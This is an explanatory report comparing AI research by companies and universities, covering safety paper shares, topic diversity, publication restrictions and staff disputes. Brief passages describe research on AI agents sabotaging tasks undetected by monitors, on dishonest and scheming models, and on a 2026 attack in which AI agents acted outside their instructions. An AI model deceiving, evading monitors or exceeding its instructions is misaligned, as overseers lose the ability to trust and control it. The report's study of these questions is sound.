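A 2026 count covered all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. A language model used each title and abstract to determine whether the paper was mainly about the safety of advanced AI. It assigned most papers on fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of simpler systems to other categories.

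| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found similar growth at ten conferences, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and both relied on language models. Still, an error is very unlikely to explain a 25-fold increase.

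Among roughly 2,300 safety papers with full text available, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together make up about a tenth of the total. The real share could be lower, because a paper with authors at two of the companies counts twice, or slightly higher, because the search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations. A company with an author on a paper also didn't necessarily lead the work. Google DeepMind appears to have led 42 of its 107 papers.

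Most of the growth in safety papers at these conferences has come from newcomers with no link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026.

A lot of company research doesn't appear in conference papers, since companies often publish on their own websites or not at all. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that universities have abandoned safety research to the companies.

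### Why citations tell a different story

A tenth of the papers can still have a large influence. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, OpenAI's generative AI papers averaged 278 citations each, Meta's 196 and Anthropic's 131. The highest university average was 30, at the University of Washington. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

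A few famous papers account for much of this lead. The 2022 paper in which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback had about 13,000 citations, more than the 12,276 for all 607 of MIT's generative AI papers together. A data error left the OpenAI paper out of the citation totals, so Strauss and colleagues understate the companies' lead.

Researchers cite papers whose methods and models they use, and companies offer more of both. A university group might publish ten careful papers on the weaknesses of human feedback and get fewer citations than the company that popularized the method. Citations show that company work influences other researchers, but not that it made AI safer.

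Because of this influence, the companies' choice of topics matters more than one would expect from their number of papers. Companies favour interpretability and alignment training, for example, and these topics also make up 28% and 20% of the safety papers in the conference count. Academics may have followed the companies, or both groups may have chosen topics where progress looked likely.

### How the definition changes the answer

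For several years, the usual figure for safety's share of AI research was 2%, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles came out from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Safety articles roughly quadrupled over each period, but AI research as a whole grew too, and both reports put safety at about 2% of the total.

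ETO used a very broad definition of AI safety, and the groups of papers it highlighted included work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A narrower definition would have given a smaller share. From 2019 to 2023, just under 1% of the papers at the three machine learning conferences were specifically about the safety of advanced AI.

| Count | What it treats as safety | Where it looked | Share |
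|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Almost anything linked to safety or security | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety, reliability, bias, privacy and policy | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020–2025 | 12% to 16% |
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| The three-conference count | Safety of advanced AI | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2026 | 8.3% |

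The choice of papers to search matters as much as the definition. Papers from the top conferences and leading laboratories are mostly about the kinds of AI that worry people, whereas ETO's database also includes thousands of papers that use AI to inspect crops or read X-rays, few of which need a safety section. The 2% figure was a fair estimate for its time, but it badly understates today's interest in safety at the leading conferences.

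These percentages don't show whether companies do enough safety research. The share needed could be below 2% or above 8%, depending on how severe the danger is, how hard the problems are, and how many of the field's uses are harmless.

### Which kinds of safety research companies choose

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then predicted which areas would attract more company research over the next few years.

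| Area | Share of papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Improving training from human feedback | 39% | Stay common |
| Interpretability | 24% | Stay common |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual situations) | 13% | Stay common |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 11% | Stay common |
| Reducing power-seeking | 4% | Grow somewhat |
| Honesty | 4% | Grow somewhat |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 3% | Stay neglected |
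| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% | Grow somewhat |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 1% | Stay neglected |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0% | Stay neglected |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 0% | Grow somewhat |

Human feedback and interpretability made up 50 of the 80 papers. The differences at the bottom of the table mean much less, because 4% is three papers and 1% is one. Each paper also counted toward only one category, even if it fitted several.

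Companies have built model organisms, which are models made to misbehave, although Delaney and colleagues expected them to avoid this work because the results could alarm the public and invite regulation. The 2025 papers that Arb Research lists include several such experiments. Researchers at OpenAI studied models that had learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then began to misbehave much more widely, and looked for the internal features responsible. Researchers at Anthropic assembled a varied set of dishonest models to find out which lie-detection methods worked. Anthropic also has a team that stress-tests its alignment methods.

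Delaney and colleagues allowed for this possibility, noting that Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue it against its commercial interests. The failure suggests that the values of founders and staff, which their analysis left out, matter. A less flattering explanation is that striking experiments attract attention and talented recruits.

The prediction about safety by design has held up better. The main company papers in Arb Research's lists work with ordinary neural networks rather than fundamentally new designs. In July 2026, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, complained that the companies relied on spotting bad behaviour when "detection is not prevention". A British government agency has put £59 million into research on AI with safety guarantees, so public money has started to fill this gap.

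The safety of interacting AI systems has probably stayed neglected too. Most of the relevant 2025 company papers study one model at a time, or one model monitoring another. Interactions between even much simpler programs can be dangerous. In 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Nobody had designed them to do this, and testing each program alone might not have revealed the problem.

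The zero for this area in 2024 was misleading, however. DeepMind had already released Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it partly because its title contained none of the search keywords. Meta, which Delaney and colleagues had not included, published a method in 2025 for training two AI agents to work together on safety. So companies do some of this work, though much less than on single models.

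The predictions of growth were mostly right. In control research, Anthropic built a test of whether an AI agent can sabotage a task without a monitoring system detecting it. Google DeepMind tested how well its models could act stealthily and understand their own situation. Both companies published work on detecting lies or deception. Company interest in unlearning is harder to judge, because many of the 2025 papers on it came from mixed groups of academics and independent researchers.

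These verdicts are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its survey and listed only a selection of papers, so the survey can't be used to calculate new percentages. But by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was praising Anthropic's tests for scheming, which fits the growth in research on disloyal models.

A university or charity can take up research that companies neglect only if someone there wants to do it. Since 2019, researchers of all kinds have produced 45 papers at the three conferences on safety among interacting AI systems, or 2% of the safety total. They produced nine on control and five on model organisms, although some similar work was counted under deception. Universities have not made up for the lack of company research in these areas, at least at the venues where academics most want to publish.

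### Medicine, misinformation and other high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also looked for papers on areas where AI products can do serious harm. Universities wrote more papers overall, so the last two columns of the table adjust for that.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
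| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Influence on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies fell well behind universities on medicine, misinformation and finance. They were twice as likely as universities to study accuracy, which paying customers want from a chatbot. Without the accuracy papers, the overall comparison would change from 4% against 6% to about 3% against 5%. Companies and universities gave equally little attention to the remaining topics. Neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, even though both topics were already the subject of lawsuits.

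The method was a crude keyword search. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician", so a study of how AI could help doctors write notes would count even if it ignored the risks. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were also safety papers. The search would also miss a study of harm to patients that used none of the chosen words. The table is therefore a better measure of interest in these areas than of research on harm.

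There were other signs of neglect. Only four papers in the collection dealt with the moderation and filtering that chatbots depend on every day. Between 15% and 35% of the papers on testing had much to do with AI systems already in use, according to a rough estimate from two language models.

### Responsible AI research outside the leading laboratories

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger set of companies. Of 519 companies that owned an AI patent and had published at least one AI paper, only 34.5% published anything on responsible AI, defined as work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, between 2010 and 2022.

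That figure probably makes companies look worse than they are. A manufacturer whose only paper was on predicting machine breakdowns would count among the 65.5% with nothing on responsible AI. It is fairer to compare the 100 companies and the 100 universities that do the most AI research. The companies published about as much conventional AI research as the universities but less on responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates similar to those of elite universities.

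Ahmed and colleagues sorted the papers with a trained classifier, which agreed with human checks 92.4% of the time. Errors of almost 8% could matter a lot because responsible AI papers are so rare. But a keyword search and a separate language model produced the same overall pattern, which makes the result more believable.

The companies that did take part were influential. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at three leading responsible AI conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. Company papers tended to cover a narrower range of subjects, with less on moral questions and the environment.

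Ahmed and colleagues also found that company patents rarely cite responsible AI research, and took this as a sign that the research has little effect on products. Patents are a weak measure of that effect, because a company can fix a biased hiring tool without patenting the repair. The study also stops in 2022, before ChatGPT brought AI products to a mass audience. More recent evidence is still consistent with the study's conclusion. According to Stanford HAI, developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, while reports of AI incidents are increasing.

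### Loss of control or present harms?

Much of this disagreement is about which dangers deserve the most attention. People who worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, think companies should be researching deceptive models. People more concerned about the harm AI already does see that research as a distraction.

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk for declining attention to problems such as bias in released products. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety treats harm to humanity as a whole as a catastrophe but harm to Black people as mere bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers in that count, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

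The last comparison is partly circular. Silva instructed a language model to file papers on discrimination, lost privacy and unfair decisions under ethics, and papers on misuse and loss of control under safety. Each paper could have only one label, so the safety papers were bound to contain less about discrimination. The near absence of race is harder to dismiss, since safety measures can treat groups differently. For example, a filter against abusive language may block harmless messages in African American English.

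On the other side, Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said of extinction that once it happens "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton has called AI that replaces humans as the dominant intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Their argument depends on how likely the disaster is and whether research can prevent it. A project that lowered the chance of a disaster killing 8 billion people by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, more than a project certain to save 1,000. If the reduction were one in 100 million, the average would fall to 80 lives and the other project would be far better. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so careful people can disagree completely about which project is better.

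Critics can also reject the calculation itself. People who lose a job or medical care to a biased system suffer a definite injustice, and it may seem wrong to leave them without help because of a guess about the future. The people making the guess also rarely suffer the present harm themselves. Supporters of work on existential risk can reply that future victims deserve protection too and have even less say.

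Grades from the Future of Life Institute suggest that AI companies fall short on both current harms and existential safety, and do worse on the second. The institute, which itself focuses on large-scale risks, gave Anthropic a B− for its handling of current harms and a D+ for existential safety. OpenAI got a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. These grades cover company practices in general, not just research, and it may be harder to earn a good grade for preventing a disaster that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

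AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom discuss any of this with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that only 9.5% used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4% of 3,555 papers did not seriously engage with the other field. In that study, 59 papers tried to build on shared problems and only 32 were openly hostile, although the two camps argue bitterly in public.

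Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the fields could cooperate on shared problems, such as making AI systems easier to understand. A method that shows why a model turned down a loan application might also help to show that another model is deceiving its developer. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 also brought the two sets of concerns closer together, because AI agents acting outside their instructions are no longer only a future danger. Other problems overlap much less. Research on keeping AI from helping someone build a biological weapon will do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased program, so a company with a limited safety budget still has to choose between the two.

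## Has company leadership narrowed basic research?

Commercial pressure could squeeze out other research besides safety work. If everyone had backed the most popular AI method of 1990, the field might have lost neural networks, which today's AI depends on. Some researchers now think companies have put so much money and talent into neural networks that other ideas no longer get a fair chance.

### Measuring diversity

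Counting topics doesn't measure how evenly papers are spread among them, so it can't show whether a field is narrow. Suppose two fields cover the same four topics: neural networks for images, neural networks for text, logical reasoning, and evolutionary search, which improves a solution through random changes and selection. In the even field, each topic gets 25% of the papers. In the lopsided field, neural networks for images get 85% and the other topics get 5% each.

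One way to compare the fields is to pick two papers at random and work out how likely they are to share a topic. If $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic *i*, the chance is

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

This comes to 25% in the even field and 73% in the lopsided one. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Another common measure, Shannon entropy, is higher when the topic of a randomly chosen paper is harder to guess.

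Both measures treat all topics as equally different, although two uses of neural networks have more in common with each other than with logic. The Rao-Stirling index allows for this by taking the average distance between the topics of two random papers:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*. In this example it is 0.2 for the two neural network topics and 0.8 for every other pair. Weitzman's measure also uses distances, but not the number of papers on each topic. It arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the distances at which the branches join.

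| Measure | Even field | Lopsided field |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that two papers share a topic | 25% | 73% |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.525 | 0.165 |
| Weitzman's measure | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Weitzman's measure gives both fields the same score because both still contain all four topics. It can show whether unfashionable ideas are still being studied, but not whether researchers have crowded into one topic.

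### Companies and universities compared

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) applied these measures to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, in *A narrowing of AI research?* They used category and vocabulary to pick out the AI papers from 1.84 million on all subjects, posted up to August 2020. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into topics, such as medical scans or online advertising. They dropped the vague topics, which left about 560.

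Measures that account for how many papers each topic gets show diversity rising strongly after 2012 and levelling off from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier, and its recent trend depended on how the researchers calculated distance. The results were broadly similar when they repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic algorithm and an equal number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline. "Stagnation" therefore describes the main finding better than "narrowing".

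The difference between companies and universities was clearer. Klinger and his co-authors repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, either all with a company author or all without one. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

The pattern was weaker in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that adjusted for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of the 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations were very uncertain. Narrow research may be as much a feature of famous institutions as of companies.

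Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, product recommendations, advertising and ways to make GPUs run faster. Universities did relatively more on health, pandemics, law and ethics, and on methods other than neural networks. But universities also did more on self-driving vehicles, and companies did more on the safety problem of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network.

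### Company power or a successful method?

The field may have converged on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, simply because it worked so well. The 2012 result that made it famous came from the University of Toronto, and a professor with no company funding had good reason to switch after seeing it. Luck also helped, because chips made for video games turned out to suit deep learning's decades-old ideas.

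A method that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, even if a rival method would have done better with the same investment. More users attract better software, chips and training, which then attract more users. Klinger and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where early military demand committed the industry to a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use.

Companies provided much of the investment that kept deep learning ahead, so the two explanations overlap. But companies took part in fewer than a fifth of the AI papers, so they could not narrow the field much without also changing what other people study. Company papers averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for papers without a company author, and still had about twice as many after adjusting for year, topic and number of institutions. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author.

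Citations don't prove that academics copied companies' choice of topics, but timing is slightly better evidence. Hagendorff and Meding studied 10,000 conference papers and found that academic papers took up fashionable topics about two years after company papers did, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023). Academics may have followed the companies, or the companies may just have had the chips to start sooner.

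A better test would follow researchers before and after they joined a company or began working with one. Klinger and colleagues proposed such a study but had not done it. Most likely, deep learning's success started the convergence and company money then strengthened it, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Not all diversity is valuable. A department may keep working on an old method because its professors never learned a new one, which would raise the field's diversity score without helping anyone. The stronger case for diversity is that old and new ideas can work well together. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with a much older technique for searching through possible moves.

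### Novel papers and popular papers

University research also looks more original by another measure. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined which sources were cited together in AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. A paper that cites two sources rarely cited together is probably combining ideas in an unusual way. One highly unusual paper used neural networks and a branch of statistics to read chest X-rays. In 2020, the median score for unusual combinations was 2.8 times as high for university teams as for company teams.

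Papers by company teams were cited more than papers by university teams. Company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely to be among the most-cited tenth. Over the whole period, company papers received roughly 30% more citations in their first three years, or about 20% more after adjusting for team size, seniority, year and field.

Teams that mixed university and company researchers were cited the most, but their work was less novel than that of university teams. How novel and how widely cited a paper was seemed to depend on who led the project. Papers with academics as first and last authors, the positions that usually go to the people who guide the work, were more novel and less cited than papers with company researchers in those positions.

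Liang and colleagues accept that their measure may not capture what people usually mean by novelty. A routine use of neural networks in an obscure branch of medicine could score well. Google's transformer paper mostly cited other machine learning work, so it may have scored as quite conventional.

Färber and Tampakis used a much broader database that included journals and smaller conferences. They found that universities still produced the vast majority of AI papers, but that papers with a company author received more citations and much more attention online. Some of that attention may be due to the companies' fame and publicity departments. The citation lead may also be fairly recent, since an earlier study they discuss, by Hartmann and Henkel, found no significant lead for companies in 15,000 papers from 2004 to 2016.

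Academics could still be adopting the companies' habits. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) looked for signs of this in about 9,250 papers with released code. University teams covered more varied topics than company teams in all four areas of AI in the sample. They also formally published 23% of their papers after posting a draft online, compared with 5% for company teams. Company teams put more work into making their code easy to use.

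University teams that worked alone had therefore kept many of their own habits in choosing topics. Teams with both university and company authors chose topics much as company teams did, and papers with even one company author tended to combine topics more conventionally. Houssard concludes that any convergence is happening through these collaborations. But academics who already liked the companies' topics were probably more willing to work with companies, so the collaborations may not have changed anyone's interests.

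| Study | Papers | Who was cited more | Who was broader or more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | arXiv, to August 2020 | Papers with a company author | Papers without one |
| Liang and colleagues | AI conferences, 1995–2020 | Mixed teams, then companies | Universities |
| Färber and Tampakis | All kinds of venues, about a decade | Papers with a company author | Not compared |
| Houssard | Papers with released code | Mixed teams, then universities | Universities |

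The studies' findings are more consistent on breadth than on citations. Only Houssard found university teams ahead of company teams on citations, perhaps because the sample left out papers without code and had fewer than 500 papers by companies alone.

Three of the four studies also use data from before ChatGPT. Safety research has since grown greatly at the main machine learning conferences, which shows that the field can still take up new questions. However, most of the new work is also about neural networks.

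### What influential papers say they are for

Topic counts don't show why researchers think their work is worth doing. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through the main sections sentence by sentence and noted every quality the authors presented as desirable.

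| What the paper valued or discussed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working well on new data) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| Some justification of how the work met that need | 15% |
| Any mention of possible harm | 2% |

Only one of the 100 papers discussed possible harm, and one other mentioned it. None referred to justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Birhane and colleagues argue that even values that sound neutral can favour the powerful. For example, judging performance on huge datasets gives an advantage to organisations that can afford them.

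It is easier to defend these papers for not mentioning society's needs than for not mentioning harm. Inventing a social benefit for every theorem would not improve the science, and conference papers are short. But many of the methods were already close to practical use, and a sentence on how someone might misuse them would have taken little space.

These figures cover company and university papers together, so companies alone should not be blamed for them. Company influence did grow over the decade. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%, though 81% of the later papers still had a link to a university. The figures also predate 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began to require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

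Reading papers this closely is slow, and the readers agreed only moderately on which values appeared in a given paper, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses automatic methods to extend the approach to other parts of computer science. It leaves for later work whether a paper's values vary with its source of funding, which is the question that matters most here.

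### Will companies keep doing basic research?

Companies in other industries have had great research laboratories and then given them up. In the 1960s, scientists at the chemical company DuPont published more in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than MIT and Caltech combined. Arora and Belenzon (2023) report in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that DuPont's scientific articles fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its yearly US patents more than doubled.

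Many large American firms made the same change. Relative to sales, their scientific publications fell by about half between 1980 and 2015, while their patents showed no similar drop. The share of business research and development spending that went to basic and applied research, rather than development, fell from about 30% in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015.

Arora and Belenzon's explanation is close to Nelson and Arrow's argument that others capture much of the benefit of a firm's research. Company inventors increasingly built on their own firm's published science, but rivals' use of it grew faster. Government purchasing also changed. During the Cold War, a firm that won a research race could often expect a large government order without further competition. Contracts awarded without competition fell from almost 60% of US government procurement in 1980 to a little over 30% in 2020.

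Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where the corporate laboratory still flourishes. The companies that built the first great laboratories worked with advanced technology in areas where university research lagged, and many had plenty of money and little competition. AI companies also have plenty of money, and universities lag behind them in compute, but competition among the companies is fierce. Google published the transformer, and within a year OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT, which may make managers hesitate to publish later discoveries.

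The public would lose something if company laboratories withdrew. Shockley's transistor became a commercial success only because chemists and metallurgists, also at Bell Laboratories, had learned to make extremely pure crystals. Google's translation system similarly needed computer scientists, chip designers and database engineers to work together. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, concluded that small firms and university technology offices could not fully replace such corporate research.

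### The mathematical results of 2026

AI companies were still doing basic research in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

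In September, OpenAI solved another of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

That month OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two academics, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, and Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth in the time needed to solve the puzzle. OpenAI's AI found a method that avoids it. Samoilova (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального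 времени* that Anthropic's models reached the same result independently.

The discovery has no direct practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The result matters because many proofs that other problems are hard assume the hypothesis is true.

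These projects are basic in content, but the OECD defines basic research by its purpose, and a company may have wanted to test its model or impress customers. Such motives could make this research last longer than DuPont's. A proof about prime numbers brings the company worldwide publicity and gives rivals little they can sell. But rivals could immediately use a better method of training neural networks, so companies may keep publishing pure mathematics while sharing less of their basic research on AI itself. The publicity may fade, however, once such proofs become routine.

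The proofs also show that companies now study a wider range of questions, including some far from advertising and product recommendations. Their range of methods may not have grown, however, because they did this work with the same deep learning methods that they use for chatbots.

Few academics could have produced these results in the same way, because the refutation came from an internal OpenAI system (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The company published the manuscript and the Lean files, so outsiders can study the proof, but they can't use the system on their own problems.

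Academics have nevertheless done much of the work to make the proof understandable. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign secrecy agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group wrote a clearer one before the public release. Organisers planned a fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027.

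The Riemann proof will probably need even more of this work. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and mainly hoped a proof would bring new ideas, but Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that they can't yet tell whether it contains any. They are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If Masullo's proof is correct, it may teach them more at first because people can read it.

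## Can outsiders see and check what companies find?

Mathematicians can check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because he released all of it. A company that reports on the safety of its own chatbot usually releases much less. Outsiders may get a summary of the tests without the data behind them, and they can't tell which findings the company decided not to publish.

### Who decides what companies publish

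In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. They cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary of their article, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers must get several approvals before publishing.

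Managers at Google DeepMind refused to release some papers at all. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists papers with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models and papers in which Gemini compared badly with its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that managers also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, apparently so that Google would not look hostile. A company would understandably keep a better training method to itself, but withholding unfavorable comparisons and rivals' weaknesses is harder to defend, because people choosing between two chatbots would like to know which one did worse, and OpenAI's customers would want its weaknesses fixed.

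DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research with academics. Some researchers left because of a ban on publishing, which one scientist called "a career killer". Researchers have accepted about 20% less pay for jobs that let them publish, so Google may also have to pay more to keep the rest.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. More than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold2. DeepMind had already become more guarded before the *Financial Times* article. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it left out the code, and academics waited six months for a version they could run themselves.

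A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economics team's scope.

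Much of this testimony is anonymous, and some of it comes from people who left unhappy. Still, the accounts from the two companies are similar, and DeepMind admits that it changed its policy.

Selective review can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies of its chatbot, 10 reassuring and 10 worrying. If reviewers approve nine reassuring studies and four worrying ones for publication, readers see 13 studies, 69% of them reassuring, compared with 50% of all 20.

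### What employees may say

When a company doesn't publish a finding, its staff may still tell the public about it. Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 showed how risky this can be for them.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

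Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals without seeing what the three shared. OpenAI had let METR publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August, which a company determined to hide bad news would not have done. But either way, OpenAI employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to say less.

The other dispute was about a clause in contracts at DeepMind in London that forbids employees to disparage the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, cites a *Washington Post* article reporting that many employees there had accepted the clause and dozens had joined an internal discussion about it. One of them thought it served "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply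 the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with helping to force the change.

Researchers with the old contracts want Google to change those too. They have a point, because managers can break a promise not to enforce a clause far more easily than they can restore a deleted one.

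### Are companies publishing less?

Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed in January 2026 that companies were withholding some research they might once have shared. A count of papers by Strauss and colleagues might confirm this. They found that several institutions released fewer public papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research to building Gemini probably contributed.

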